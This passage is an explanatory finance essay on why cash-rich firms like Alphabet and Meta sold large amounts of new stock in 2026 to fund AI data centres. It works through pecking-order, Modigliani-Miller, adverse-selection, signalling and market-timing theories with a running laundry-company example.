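# Why cash-rich firms sell new shares during the AI investment boom

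## Why a share sale by a cash-rich firm needs explaining

A seasoned equity offering is a sale of new shares by a company whose shares already trade. In the textbook case, the seller is short of money. On 1 June 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, announced that it would sell $80 billion of new stock to help pay for AI data centres. Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) called it one of the largest equity deals of all time. Alphabet was not short of money in any ordinary sense. According to its investor presentation from that week (Alphabet, 2026), it had $127 billion in cash and marketable securities and $81 billion of debt at the end of March, and it had just borrowed another $20 billion without apparent trouble. In October Meta, the owner of Facebook, followed with a sale of about $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B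 stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). Why would companies like these sell shares?

Large American companies had mostly been buying back shares for two decades. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, says in Axios' *Here comes the stock deluge* (2026) that buybacks and other forces had shrunk the supply of public shares year after year since the early 2000s. Alphabet's plan to sell shares surprised investors, and its stock fell about 4%.

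Under the pecking order, a standard theory of corporate finance, firms use internal cash first, then debt, and sell shares only once they have run out of financial slack, meaning cash, marketable securities and whatever they can still safely borrow. The AI spenders appeared to follow this order. investingLive's *First they came for the free cash flow* (2026) describes them spending the cash their businesses generated, then borrowing, and then, in Alphabet's case, turning to shareholders. But Alphabet still had $127 billion in cash and marketable securities, before counting any borrowing room.

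### The terms, in one small firm

A hypothetical laundry company has 100 shares, no debt and $150 in the bank. The company, including its cash, is worth $1,000, so each share is worth $10.

In a normal year the laundry's operating cash flow is $120, which is what it brings in minus what it pays for wages, power and tax. It spends $80 of this on replacing worn machines, which is capital expenditure, and the remaining $40 is its free cash flow. Then the managers decide to build a second plant. Capital expenditure rises to $220 for the year and free cash flow falls to minus $100.

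The laundry can pay the $100 from its bank balance and still have $50. It can borrow the $100, which raises its leverage, the share of its funding that comes from debt, from zero to about 9% ($100 out of $1,100). Or it can sell ten new shares at $10 each.

Alphabet's gap was smaller in proportion. Its operating cash flow was $174 billion over the twelve months to March, and it planned capital expenditure of $180 billion to $190 billion for 2026. The same cash flow in 2026 would leave it $6 billion to $16 billion short, before dividends and buybacks. That gap is small compared with $127 billion, but it could grow because the company expected to spend significantly more in 2027.

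If the laundry sells the ten shares, the old holders' stake falls from 100% to about 91%. This fall is called dilution. It does not necessarily cost the old holders money, though newspapers usually treat it as a loss. If the new plant is worth what it cost, the laundry now has $1,100 of assets and 110 shares, so each share is still worth $10.

Earnings per share make dilution look worse than it is. Suppose the laundry earns $60 a year. Until the new plant opens, that profit is spread over 110 shares instead of 100, so earnings per share drop from 60 cents to about 55. But each share also has a claim on the unfinished plant, which earnings per share leave out. The same caution applies to the 2% figure for dilution of Alphabet's earnings per share in Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts*.

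Selling new shares at a fair price does not by itself change the share price, so Axios's explanation for Alphabet's 4% fall, that investors were digesting the dilution, is incomplete. Investors must have changed their minds about what the company was worth or what it would do with the money, or else they wanted a discount for buying so much stock at once.

Old holders lose if the firm sells new shares too cheaply. Suppose the laundry sells ten new shares at $8 when they are worth $10. It now has $1,080 and 110 shares, or $9.82 a share, so the old holders lose about $18 in total and the buyers gain it. At a price of $12, the old holders gain about $18 at the buyers' expense. Old holders can also lose when the price is right, if managers waste the proceeds. If the laundry raises $100 by selling the ten shares at $10 and builds a plant worth only $50, every share falls to $9.55.

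The $8 case casts doubt on one popular reading of the Alphabet sale, that the company was growing surer of the returns on its AI spending. Morningstar's analysts read it that way, but they also valued the shares at $433, while Alphabet was selling stock to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway at about $350. If the analysts were right about the value, Alphabet sold at a discount of nearly a fifth, almost the same as the laundry selling a $10 share for $8. Managers that confident would have had a strong reason to borrow instead.

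### The benchmark in which funding does not matter

In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under certain conditions, a firm's value does not depend on whether it funds its investments with debt or shares. *The Modigliani-Miller theorems* (Pagano, 2005) explains that the firm is worth the present value of the cash its assets will produce, and that splitting this cash between lenders and shareholders does not change the total.

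Their proof relies on what investors can do for themselves. Suppose the laundry raises its $100 either by selling ten shares or by borrowing at 5%. Its $1,100 of assets will be worth $1,320 after a good year and $990 after a bad one. If it sells shares, each of the 110 shares will be worth $12 or $9. If it borrows, it will owe $105, and each of the 100 shares will be worth $12.15 or $8.85, so borrowing widens the gap between a good year and a bad one.

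An investor with $100 who likes that wider spread does not need the laundry to borrow. She can borrow $10 herself at 5%, buy eleven shares of the debt-free laundry, and finish with $121.50 or $88.50, the same as if she had bought ten shares of the indebted laundry. An investor who dislikes debt can cancel its effect by holding ten shares of the indebted laundry and lending $10. If the two laundries traded at different total values, investors would sell shares in the more expensive one, reproduce its payoffs by combining shares in the cheaper one with their own borrowing or lending, and keep the difference until the gap closed.

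Real companies don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Miller wrote thirty years later that "showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does." Every explanation of why a cash-rich firm sells shares has to drop at least one of those assumptions, and it helps to identify which.

- Equal information. The buyers of the laundry's shares knew they were worth $10. If only the managers know, buyers have to guess from the fact that managers are selling. Their fear that well-informed sellers come forward mainly when the price is too high is adverse selection, and in the best-known model, by Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf in 1984, it makes a share sale bad news. Anyone who reads a sale as a sign of confidence starts from the same gap in knowledge and needs some reason for investors to draw the happier conclusion.
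- Correct prices. If the market will pay $12 for a $10 share, selling is simply profitable for the old holders. This is market timing.
- No default costs. Bankruptcy eats up money in legal fees and lost business, and it damages directors' reputations. A firm may sell shares to stay well away from it.
- No taxes. Interest payments reduce a company's tax bill and dividends do not, so taxes push towards debt and make a share sale harder to explain. Modigliani and Miller themselves worked out that American firms ought to borrow more than they did. For a firm that is avoiding debt, the lost tax saving is the price of its caution.
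- Steady access to markets. In the benchmark a firm can raise money on any day at a fair price. *Capital Supply Uncertainty, Cash Holdings* drops this assumption and has firms search for investors whenever they need funds. Bolton, Chen and Wang, in *Market Timing Investment and Risk Management*, let the cost of outside money vary over time, and find that a firm may sell shares in good markets with no immediate need for the cash. That is the insurance explanation.

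The University of Delaware lecture notes *Modigliani and Miller Proposition* add the condition that investment policy is fixed, meaning the firm does the same projects however it pays for them. Villamil's *Modigliani–Miller Theorem* lists commitment, information and access to markets among the frictions that make the choice of funding matter. Commitment is the one that fails here, because managers who cannot bind themselves to spend well may use shareholders' money for projects they would never have built if they had to pay a lender interest.

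### How each kind of sale works and when the cash arrives

Alphabet and Meta together used five kinds of share sale, and the first and last payments are more than a year apart.

In an underwritten sale, banks buy the new shares from the company at an agreed price and immediately resell them to investors, usually for slightly more. The banks bear the risk that some shares go unsold. They commonly also get an option to buy extra shares, which is one reason a deal can end up larger than announced. The company receives the cash within days. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), a notice from the law firm acting for Alphabet, dates the closing of the common stock sale to 4 June, three days after the announcement.

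An at-the-market programme is slower and more flexible. The company signs an agreement with a few banks, which sell new shares on the exchange at the market price, up to a maximum amount. The cash arrives gradually over months. The company does not have to sell any shares and can stop if the price drops. Buyers cannot tell whether their shares came from the company or another investor.

A private placement is a sale to one or a few chosen buyers at a negotiated price. Berkshire Hathaway bought shares from Alphabet this way, and Alphabet's launch announcement (2026) gave the price before the public sale had been priced. The placement closed on 4 June, the same day as the underwritten sale of common stock.

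Mandatory convertible preferred stock takes longer to explain. Buyers pay in full at the start, collect a fixed dividend for about three years, and then have to accept ordinary shares. The number of shares depends on the price at that point. Say the laundry sells $100 of this stock, with $10 and $12 as the two reference prices:

- below $10, holders get ten shares and bear the loss;
- between $10 and $12, they get however many shares make up $100;
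- above $12, they get 8⅓ shares, and so share in any further rise.

The company gets its cash on day one and never has to repay the stock in cash, but it pays dividends in the meantime. Alphabet also planned to spend part of the proceeds on capped calls, which are options bought from banks to offset some of the dilution if the share price rises. If the laundry's shares reach $15, its 8⅓ new shares are worth $125, compared with the $100 it received. An option on the same number of shares that pays out on the rise from $12 to $15 would cover the $25 difference. The payout stops growing above $15, which is the cap.

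The forward sale agreement, which Meta chose for its common stock, is the oddest of the five. Banks may borrow existing shares from other investors and sell them to the public, and the company receives nothing at that point. Later it issues new shares to the banks and collects the cash, at a price largely set on the first day. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) reports that Meta expected about $24.9 billion before expenses, with settlement due by 19 November 2027, almost 13 months after the sale.

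A firm with bills due this month would not choose a forward sale, which sets the share price now but brings in the cash later. A forward sale suits a firm that has no immediate use for the money and either likes today's price or worries about next year's. It also suits a firm that expects a bill in 2027, so the delay rules out an emergency but few other reasons for selling.

### What each explanation predicts

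There are four competing explanations for these sales: managers may be signalling confidence, selling while the share price is high, insuring against a downturn, or avoiding more debt. Two other explanations imply that there is no puzzle. The firms may have needed the cash, though not on the day they announced the sale, or managers may simply like having money to spend.

The table lists the evidence to expect under each explanation. The second column covers the announcement return, which is the change in the share price around the news minus the change expected from the market's overall movement.

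| Explanation | Announcement return | Returns in later years | Use of the money | Later borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of confidence | A rise, or a smaller fall than most share sales bring | Ordinary, or good if investors were slow to believe it | Prompt spending on the projects managers talked up | Normal borrowing as income grows |
| High price | A fall, as buyers guess why managers are selling | Poor | Nothing pressing; cash may pile up | Little for a while; perhaps borrowing to buy shares back if the price drops |
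| Insurance against a downturn | A small fall or none | Ordinary in good times, better than cash-poor rivals in a slump | Kept in reserve until other funding dries up | Borrowing room left unused until a slump |
| Avoiding more debt | A small fall | Ordinary, perhaps slightly lower because the shares carry less risk | Long-lived assets with uncertain payoffs | Low at first, rising once the assets earn steadily |
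| Cash needed soon after all | A fall, larger if the shortfall is a surprise | No clear prediction | Gone within a year or two | Continues alongside, perhaps with more share sales |
| Managers wanting money to spend | A large fall | Ordinary if investors priced in the waste at once, poor if not | Weak projects | Low, since interest payments would tie managers' hands |

The borrowing entry for avoiding debt follows a model in *Financing Uncertain Growth*, in which a firm typically pays for expansion with shares. The firm may wait years before borrowing more, so the prediction takes years to check.

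A price fall on the day fits almost every row of the table, so Alphabet's 4% drop counts against the confidence reading but does little to separate the others. Comparing many firms on several columns at once separates them better. In *Timing, investment opportunities, managerial discretion, and the security issue decision*, Jung, Kim and Stulz (1996) tested three theories (the pecking order, market timing and managers' taste for spending) against firms' choice of debt or shares, the price reaction and what the firms did next. In the 1994 version of the paper, they report that firms with good investment opportunities had smaller price falls when they sold shares, and then grew substantially. Firms that sold shares without such opportunities had larger falls, and then invested more than comparable firms that had borrowed. The second pattern matches the last row of the table.

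The column on the use of the money is the easiest to misread, because the proceeds of a share sale mix with the firm's other cash. Suppose the laundry sells its ten shares and then builds its plant. Its managers can truthfully say that the sale paid for the plant, yet without the sale the laundry could have built the plant and still had $50 in the bank. If it had started the year with $30 instead of $150, it would have been $70 short, and the same sale would have been necessary.

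## Theory: what a share sale tells investors about the firm

Myers and Majluf (1984) set out the best-known theory of share sales in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions*. They assume that managers know more about the firm than investors do, and that investors are aware of this. They then ask what a sensible buyer should conclude when the managers offer new shares. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the firm could have paid for its project some other way.

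### Why a good firm may refuse to sell

A firm owns a business worth either $150 or $50, with equal chance. It can also start a project that costs $100. The project is worth $20 more than it costs if the business is worth $150, and $10 more if the business is worth $50. The managers know which firm they run, but investors know only the odds. The firm has no cash, it must start the project now or lose it, and for the moment it can raise the $100 only by selling shares. The managers act in the interest of the existing shareholders, who keep their shares and buy none of the new ones.

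Suppose investors expect the firm to sell new shares whether its existing shares are worth $170 or $60. They value the existing shares at the average, $115. With $100 of new money, they value the whole firm at $215, so the buyers get 46.5% of it and the old shareholders keep 53.5%.

If the firm is the good one, it is really worth $270 after the sale: $150 of business, a $20 gain from the project and the $100 raised. The old holders' 53.5% is worth $144.42, less than the $150 they would have had if the managers had done nothing. So the managers turn down the project, because selling underpriced shares to pay for it costs the old holders more than the $20 gain.

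The bad firm is worth $160 after the sale, and its old holders get $85.58 instead of $50. Its managers are delighted to sell.

If only the bad firm sells, investors will infer that any firm offering shares is bad and value its existing shares at $60. The bad firm still sells at that price because $60 is more than $50, but the good firm now has even less reason to sell.

| What the old holders end up with | Sale to buyers who can't tell | Sale to buyers who assume the worst | No sale |
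|---|---|---|---|
| Good firm | $144.42 | $101.25 | $150 |
| Bad firm | $85.58 | $60 | $50 |

Before the managers announce anything, the firm is worth $105, the average of $150 and $60. If they announce a share sale, its value falls to $60. The $105 is $10 less than the firm would be worth if it always went ahead, because half the time it passes up a gain of $20.

Adverse selection does not always stop a good firm from selling shares. If the good firm's project added $100, its old holders would be better off selling underpriced shares than missing the project. Both kinds of firm would then sell, so investors would learn nothing from the sale and the price would not move. Adverse selection is also weaker when investors are less unsure of the firm's value. Myers and Majluf ran the model with a business worth $100 on average and a project that needed $100 and added $10 on average. The firm sold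 shares and invested 94% of the time when the standard deviation of the business's value was $10, but only 28% of the time when it was $100. Investors know a good deal about a company as closely watched as Alphabet, so if it needed the money, the model would predict a fairly small fall in its share price.

### Cash first, then debt

If the firm instead has $100 in the bank, it can pay for the project itself, and the old shareholders keep the whole gain of $20 or $10. The firm doesn't have to sell shares to buyers who can't tell a good firm from a bad one. On average, the $100 in the bank adds $110 to the firm's value.

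Safe debt works just as well. In the example, the firm is worth at least $160 once it has the project, so a lender of $100 is repaid in either case and doesn't need to know which kind of firm it is. Risky debt is worse than safe debt but usually better than shares. Its value changes less than that of shares when investors learn which kind of firm it is, so the good firm gives away less value to new investors.

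This ranking is the pecking order. Myers and Majluf's basic model has a stronger result, that no firm able to borrow ever sells shares. Such a firm would choose shares only when they were overpriced by more than its debt would be, and buyers, knowing this, would refuse them. Myers and Majluf call this result the chief difficulty with their analysis, since companies do sell shares. One solution is to take the costs of heavy debt into account.

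### Selling shares with money in the bank

In this model, a share sale is the worst sign when the firm, like Alphabet, already has the cash it needs. Suppose the firm has $100 in the bank, enough for the project, and offers $100 of new shares anyway. Unsuspecting buyers would value the existing shares at $215, the earlier $115 plus the cash. At that price, the old shareholders gain about $17.50 if the firm is bad and lose about $17.50 if it is good. The project no longer offsets the good firm's loss, because it goes ahead with or without the sale. Only the bad firm has a reason to sell, so buyers who see this pay the bad firm's price, and then even the bad firm gains nothing.

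With many kinds of firm instead of two, firms withdraw from the market in stages. If firms are worth anything from $50 to $150, buyers offer the average, $100, and every firm worth more than that withdraws. The average of those left is $75, so more withdraw, and this continues until only the worst firm is left. Myers and Majluf point out that this is the economist George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which owners of good used cars don't sell because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

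A share sale by Alphabet can suggest that its shares are overpriced even if everyone understands its search business and its managers have private knowledge only about the AI projects. In the model, a firm with enough cash builds the project whether or not it sells shares, so its managers have as much reason to sell when they know the project is worse than investors think as when they know the existing business is. By contrast, a firm without cash sells shares for any worthwhile project because it would otherwise lose it. If its managers' private knowledge concerns only the project, the sale doesn't suggest overpricing.

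Taken literally, the theory implies that a firm with ample financial slack sells shares only to exploit a high price, so buyers should refuse them or value them at the worst case. Alphabet's shares fell only about 4%, so investors did not believe that.

Myers and Majluf's conclusion leaves two gaps. First, if managers know nothing that investors don't, they can sell shares at a fair price, and perhaps they come close to that just after publishing results. Second, a firm with "ample" cash for this year's project may not have enough for the next one. Selling shares now protects it against having to skip a good project later, and the value of that protection enters the calculation in the same way as the project's value did in the original example. *Debt vs. Equity and Asymmetric Information*, a review of the field by Klein, O'Brien and Peters (2002), describes a model by P. V. Viswanath in which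 a firm may do best to sell shares first and save its cash for the following period.

This second gap matters a lot for the AI spenders. Alphabet's cash covered its likely shortfall for 2026 many times over, but whether it covered later years depends on plans that investors could only guess at. Even so, Myers and Majluf advise such a firm to build up cash by holding back dividends before it sells shares to new shareholders.

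*Equity Issues and Stock Price Dynamics* extends this reasoning to infinitely many periods. Managers who think their shares are underpriced can wait for the price to recover, while those who think they are overpriced sell at once. The model predicts that share prices rise before a sale and drop when the firm announces it. It also finds no link between the size of the drop and the value of the investment that firms forgo, so the drop is a poor guide to the economic damage.

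### When a sale can be good news

Myers and Majluf argue that a share sale does not prove that a firm has a good project. In their model, a firm without one can still sell overpriced shares and put the money in the bank.

Cooney and Kalay (1993), in *Positive Information from Equity Issue Announcements*, change one assumption by allowing for projects that would lose money. They find that the share price can then either rise or fall on the news of a sale.

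In a simple example, everyone knows that a firm's business is worth $100. It has no cash and one possible project, which costs $100 and is equally likely to add or destroy $30 of value. If managers sell shares only to fund a good project, the firm is worth $115 before any announcement and $130 once it announces a sale. A firm with a bad project could also sell shares at the higher price, but if it then had to carry out the project, its existing shareholders would end up with about $96 instead of $100, so it doesn't sell.

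If the firm could bank the money instead, its existing shareholders would end up with $113, so it would sell, and the good news would be worth much less. The disagreement is therefore about whether the money must go into the project. Myers and Majluf assume that a firm can always bank it. Real firms are somewhere in between. A company that has announced it is building data centres can't easily stop, but nobody can trace which dollars paid for them.

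Investors learn about a cash-rich firm's projects from its spending plans, so a share sale gives them new information only if it suggests more spending than they expected. Alphabet tried to send that message, saying that AI was driving "an expansionary moment", according to Bloomberg. Myers and Majluf argue that such a claim is uninformative by itself, because any firm, good or bad, would like to tell investors that its prospects are great and the details secret.

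The same surprise can also be bad news. Myers and Majluf describe a model by Merton Miller and Kevin Rock in which investors already know how much a firm will invest. If the firm then raises more outside money than they expected, its business must be bringing in less cash than they thought. An unexpectedly large sale can therefore mean bigger investment plans or weaker income. Investors can usually tell which from the next quarterly accounts.

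This theory depends on whom the managers serve. If they took every worthwhile project without caring how the gains were split between old and new shareholders, a share sale would be good news or no news. The split also doesn't matter if the old shareholders buy all the new shares, because any loss they take as sellers is their gain as buyers. Myers and Majluf say they found no compelling theoretical reason to assume that managers favour old shareholders who don't trade in response to the sale. They chose the assumption because share prices fall, on average, when firms announce share sales, so those falls provide little independent support for it.

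### When shares cost the old holders less than debt

Selling shares can be cheaper than borrowing even when investors can't tell good firms from bad. *Asymmetric information and the pecking (dis)order* (Fulghieri, García and Hackbarth, 2020) gives an example in which a firm needs $60 for a new project. Afterwards the firm will be worth $300 if the project pays off, and otherwise $10 or $100, depending on its existing business.

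A good firm has a 20% chance of the lowest value and a 40% chance of each of the others, which makes it worth $162 on average. A bad firm's chances are 30%, 32% and 38%, so it is worth $149. Investors can't tell them apart and value both at $155.50.

- If the firm sells shares, the buyers need 38.6% of it. The good firm's old holders keep $99.50.
- If it borrows, lenders want a promise of $76.70, because they'll get only $10 in the worst case. The good firm's old holders keep $98.70.

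Shares are slightly cheaper than debt here because buyers price the big payoff nearly correctly. The good and bad firms have almost the same chance of it, 40% against 38%. If the bad firm's chances are instead 30%, 38% and 32%, private knowledge matters a lot for the big payoff. Shares then leave the good firm's old holders with $97, while debt still leaves them with $98.70, so debt is cheaper, as usual.

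One condition for preferring shares depends on what managers know better than investors do. Managers plausibly know a great deal about a business they have run for years and little more than anyone else about a new venture. They may well have little advantage in predicting demand for AI computing in the 2030s, since nobody has run that business yet. If so, the condition holds.

The other condition is that the debt must be risky enough to be badly mispriced. Fulghieri and colleagues state that the pecking order holds if debt is riskless or nearly so. In their larger simulation, borrowing $100 cost the good firm's existing shareholders 1.10 times as much as selling shares did. When the firm needed only $80, the ratio fell to 0.95, so borrowing was cheaper. Existing debt made new borrowing relatively more expensive, raising the ratio from 1.10 to 1.28 when the firm already owed $20 and to 1.47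 when it owed $40.

Alphabet did not meet the condition in June 2026. It had more cash than debt and had just borrowed again easily. The model better fits young firms or a data-centre company already deep in debt. It could fit Alphabet if the company borrowed much more.

Managers may also know more than lenders about how risky the firm is. Take two firms that each need $150 and will each be worth $200 on average afterwards. One will be worth exactly $200, the other $100 or $300. Shares in both are worth the same, so buyers don't need to know which firm is which. Lenders do, because the risky firm will fail to repay them in full half the time. If they can't tell the two apart, they will demand $166.67 from both, so the safe firm should sell shares to avoid overpaying for debt.

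Myers and Majluf accept this logic but think that hidden value matters more in practice than hidden risk. *Capital Structure with Asymmetric Information about Value and Risk* (Halov and Heider, 2003) covers the mixed case, where outsiders are unsure of both. That case seems the right one for AI spending. A manager who thinks the data centres are safer than bond buyers believe has an honest reason to sell shares, and this explanation comes closest to making the sale a sign of confidence.

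### What makes a signal believable

A used-car dealer's claim that a car is good proves nothing, but a long warranty is better evidence. The warranty costs little on a good car and a lot on a bad one, so a dealer with a bad car won't offer it. For a signal to be believable, Klein and colleagues require that a bad seller lose by copying it and that a good seller still gain after paying for it.

Ross (1977) applied the idea to debt in *The Determination of Financial Structure*. Klein and colleagues give a numerical version. A good firm's cash flow next year will be between $0 and $300, averaging $150. A bad firm's will be between $0 and $100, averaging $50. The manager earns 1% of the firm's market value and pays a personal penalty of $2 if the firm goes bankrupt.

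Investors conclude that any firm promising lenders $50 must be good. A bad firm's manager would gain $1 in pay by making that promise, but his firm would go bankrupt half the time, at an expected cost to him of $1, so he has no reason to make it. A good firm's manager borrows because his firm would go bankrupt only one time in six, at an expected cost to him of 33 cents. Debt therefore signals quality, and selling shares to avoid debt suggests that the manager is worried. For the signal to work, the debt must be large enough to deter a weak firm's manager.

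In *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977), investors judge a firm by the share of it that the founder keeps. Keeping a large stake exposes the founder to risk they would rather spread, so only a founder who expects the firm to do well will keep one. In the paper's worked case, the amount by which investors value the firm above its cost is proportional to −ln(1−α) − α, where α is the fraction the founder keeps. Raising α from 20% to 50% makes that amount about eight times as large. A sale to outsiders lowers α, which weakens the signal.

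A plain share sale fails the warranty test because it penalizes the wrong firm. In the cash-rich example above, selling cost the good firm's old shareholders $17.50 and gave the bad firm's old shareholders the same amount. To signal confidence, a sale needs an extra cost that an overpriced firm would find harder to bear.

Klein and colleagues report four ways a firm can signal its value to investors, drawn from a survey of signaling models by Kent Daniel and Sheridan Titman. The firm can burn money at the time of the sale, for instance by deliberately underpricing the shares. It can commit to burning money later, out of future revenue. It can build a smaller project than it would like. Or it can ask more than the market price and risk finding no buyers. Daniel and Titman find the last two the most efficient.

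Alphabet did not visibly scale down its sale or sell its shares cheaply. It reported that investors wanted more of its underwritten offering than was available, and it sold about $35 billion instead of $30 billion. An at-the-market programme sells shares at whatever the market price is. Any company that sells a huge block of stock has to give some discount, so a discount doesn't distinguish a confident seller from an ordinary one.

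The choice between ordinary shares and mandatory convertible preferred stock could show investors what managers expect. The laundry can raise $100 by selling ten ordinary shares at $10 or by selling the preferred stock. Suppose the preferred stock pays $5 a year for three years and then converts into ordinary shares, which pay nothing. If the laundry's shares end up at $8, it hands over ten shares either way, but with the preferred stock it has also paid $15 in dividends. If they end up at $15, it hands over 8⅓ shares instead of ten, which saves $25 and leaves it $10 ahead after the dividends. Managers who expect a fall should therefore prefer to sell ordinary shares, and managers who expect a rise should prefer the preferred stock. Selling the preferred stock can signal good prospects because it costs more for a firm whose shares fall. Alphabet sold both kinds, so the evidence is mixed even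 on this reading.

Managers could also buy some of the new shares with their own money, which Myers and Majluf suggest as an extension of Leland and Pyle's idea. This signal is hard to fake, at least if the purchases are large relative to the managers' wealth.

### Letting an informed buyer vouch for the price

A firm that can't prove its worth to everyone may be able to prove it to one investor in private. Myers and Majluf cite work by Tim Campbell on firms that show a bank information they would not want competitors to see. Leland and Pyle argue that financial intermediaries exist partly for this reason, since they can investigate firms and then invest their own money based on what they find. Economists call it certification when other investors take such a purchase as evidence that the price is fair. A private placement is a natural way to get certification.

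The type of security a firm sells affects how closely buyers investigate the firm. A buyer of safe debt has little reason to investigate, since the debt pays the same whatever he finds. Fulghieri and Lukin (2001) study which security a firm should sell when outsiders can produce their own information about it. They find that, depending on the circumstances, the firm should sell either risky debt or a security whose payoff grows faster the better the firm does.

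An informed investor's purchase is stronger evidence that a firm is good when the investor would lose more by being wrong or lying. In the earlier example, the firm is worth $150 or $50 and has no cash. The example now assumes that everyone will pay the good firm's price if one informed buyer takes part. If the firm is actually bad, its old holders gain about $41 and the buyers of the $100 of new shares lose about $41. An informed buyer who took the whole issue would bear that entire loss, and the firm could not afford to bribe him. Berkshire Hathaway's $10 billion was an eighth of Alphabet's planned $80 billion. A buyer who took an eighth of the issue in the example would lose about $5, and the bad firm could compensate him several times over and still leave its old holders with a gain.

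Berkshire's purchase of Alphabet shares was small for both companies, so it put little money behind Berkshire's judgement, and any certification must come from Berkshire's reputation. That reputation is stronger than most investors', but it certifies the price only if Berkshire learned something the public did not. If Berkshire relied on the published accounts, its purchase is one respected investor's opinion. Berkshire also already owned Alphabet shares. According to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Says $10 Billion Share Placement to Berkshire Affiliate Will Support AI* (2026), the 28 million shares it bought expanded its stake, which stood at nearly 106 million shares at a later quarter-end. An existing shareholder gains on its old shares if its purchase reassures other investors, whatever its reason for buying.

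Myers and Majluf's discussion of takeovers suggests that it matters who made the first approach. An unsolicited offer reveals nothing bad about the firm, but a firm that seeks a buyer raises the same doubts as one that sells shares to the public, unless it can show the buyer its private information and the buyer can check it.

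## Theory: selling shares when the price is high

In Myers and Majluf's theory, buyers protect themselves by lowering their offer until a cash-rich firm gains nothing from selling shares. Market timing works only if managers notice that their shares are overpriced and enough investors keep buying after the managers offer to sell. The finance professor Jay Ritter argues that this happens regularly. Li, Livdan and Zhang, three economists who doubt it, call his view a "window-of-opportunity" theory.

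### What the old holders gain

Let V be the true value of the firm and x the fraction by which the market overvalues it, so the market values the whole firm at V(1+x). The firm sells new shares for a total of S. The buyers hand over S for shares that are worth only S/(1+x) at the old true value, so they overpay by S·x/(1+x). But the buyers now own part of the firm, and they get back that part of what they overpaid. The old holders keep the rest:

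gain to old holders = S·x/(1+x) × V(1+x)/(V(1+x)+S)

The second term is the old holders' stake after the sale. When the laundry sold ten shares worth $10 each for $12 each, S was $120 and x was 20%, so the buyers overpaid by $20. The old holders kept 100 of the 110 shares, so they gained 100/110 of that $20, or $18.18.

If the market values a firm at $4.5 trillion and its shares are overpriced by 20%, the firm's true value is $3.75 trillion. When it sells $50 billion of new shares, the buyers overpay by $8.33 billion. The existing shareholders, who own 98.9% of the firm after the sale, gain $8.24 billion.

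| Shares too dear by | True value of the firm | Old holders' gain | Gain as a share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.09 trillion | $4.5 billion | 0.11% |
| 20% | $3.75 trillion | $8.2 billion | 0.22% |
| 50% | $3.00 trillion | $16.5 billion | 0.55% |
| 100% | $2.25 trillion | $24.7 billion | 1.1% |

Existing shareholders would gain $8.2 billion from the sale but lose $750 billion when the price returns to the true value. Someone with $10,000 of the stock would gain about $18 and lose about $1,667 in the correction. A large index fund that buys its usual proportion of the new shares gains nothing from the sale, because the amount it overpays for them cancels its gain as an existing shareholder.

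The gain to existing shareholders grows almost in proportion to the size of the sale. At the same price, a $500 billion sale would earn them $75 billion. The price would almost certainly fall in a sale that large, but a firm that sells only about 1% of itself is making little effort to exploit a 20% pricing error.

A price fall on the announcement cuts the gain too. If the shares drop 4% before the firm sells, the old holders gain about $6.5 billion instead of $8.2 billion. The managers may also be wrong about the price. If the shares turn out to be 20% too cheap, the old holders lose $12.4 billion, about 50% more than they would have gained. A manager who thinks the price is either 20% too high or 20% too low therefore needs to be at least 60% sure that it is too high for a sale to benefit the old holders on average.

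### Whether to invest the money or bank it

In *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World* (1996), the economist Jeremy Stein worked out what a sensible manager should do when investors misprice the firm. His answer depends on how patient the manager is and whether the firm needs outside money. In *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, Baker, Ruback and Wurgler (2004) distinguish this research, in which managers respond rationally to other people's mistakes, from work in which managers make the mistakes themselves.

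A patient manager whose firm has money should sell overpriced shares but should not lower the standard for new projects. Suppose the laundry has sold its ten shares for $120 and could build a second plant that costs $100 and is really worth $95. If it banks the money, it is worth $1,120, or $10.18 for each of its 110 shares. If it builds the plant, each share is worth $10.14. It should therefore bank the money or pay off debt. Because the new shares sold for 20% more than they were worth, each $100 raised cost the old holders only about $83 of true value. That does not justify building a $95 plant, because the laundry keeps the gain from selling the shares whether or not it builds.

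So a high share price can justify selling shares, but by itself it can't justify building a data centre. A firm that followed this advice would have the same capital expenditure but more cash or less debt than it would otherwise have had.

The advice changes if investors will pay $12 only while the laundry keeps building. The laundry then can't sell shares at that price without building the plant, and $10.14 a share is better for the old holders than the $10 they had at the start. They gain as long as the plant loses less than the $20 that the buyers overpaid. On the scale of the $50 billion sale, managers serving their old shareholders could waste up to $8.3 billion on projects that investors like. This matters in an AI boom, when enthusiasm for the shares may well depend on the spending.

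In Stein's analysis, an impatient manager, one who cares about this year's share price, invests in whatever the market overvalues. But a firm with plenty of cash can do that without selling shares, and since share prices usually fall when firms announce a sale, an impatient manager has a reason not to sell them.

Spending should follow the share price at firms that can invest only by selling shares. Suppose the laundry had no cash and no lender, and its shares were worth $10 but traded at $8. It would need to sell 12½ shares to build a $100 plant, and the plant would have to add $25 of value to leave the old holders no worse off. At $12 a share, the laundry would build much more readily. *Rational Stock Market Catering* calls these firms "equity dependent" and cites several studies that support the pattern. Alphabet and Meta were not equity dependent in 2026, but a manager who expected their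 firm to be so in 2028 would have a reason to sell shares at today's price.

### Why a high price-earnings ratio is not cheap money

People often say that shares are a cheap source of funds when their price is high compared with earnings. The laundry earns $60 a year and is worth $1,000, a price-earnings ratio of nearly 17. Its earnings are 6% of its value, so a treasurer might conclude that money raised by selling shares costs 6% a year. On that view, a new plant that costs $100 and earns $7 a year is worth building.

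Suppose, though, that the laundry's shareholders want a return of 10% a year. At that rate, a business that earned $60 a year forever would be worth only $600. The other $400 of the laundry's market value comes from growth that investors already expect. A new plant that earns $7 a year forever would be worth $70. If the laundry sells ten shares at $10 to build it, earnings per share rise from 60 cents to nearly 61, but the value of a share falls from $10 to $9.73, because the plant returns 7% on money that costs 10%.

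Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Rational IPO Waves*, give three reasons why a firm's market value can be high compared with its book value, which is roughly what shareholders have put in and left in:

- Investors expect high profits.
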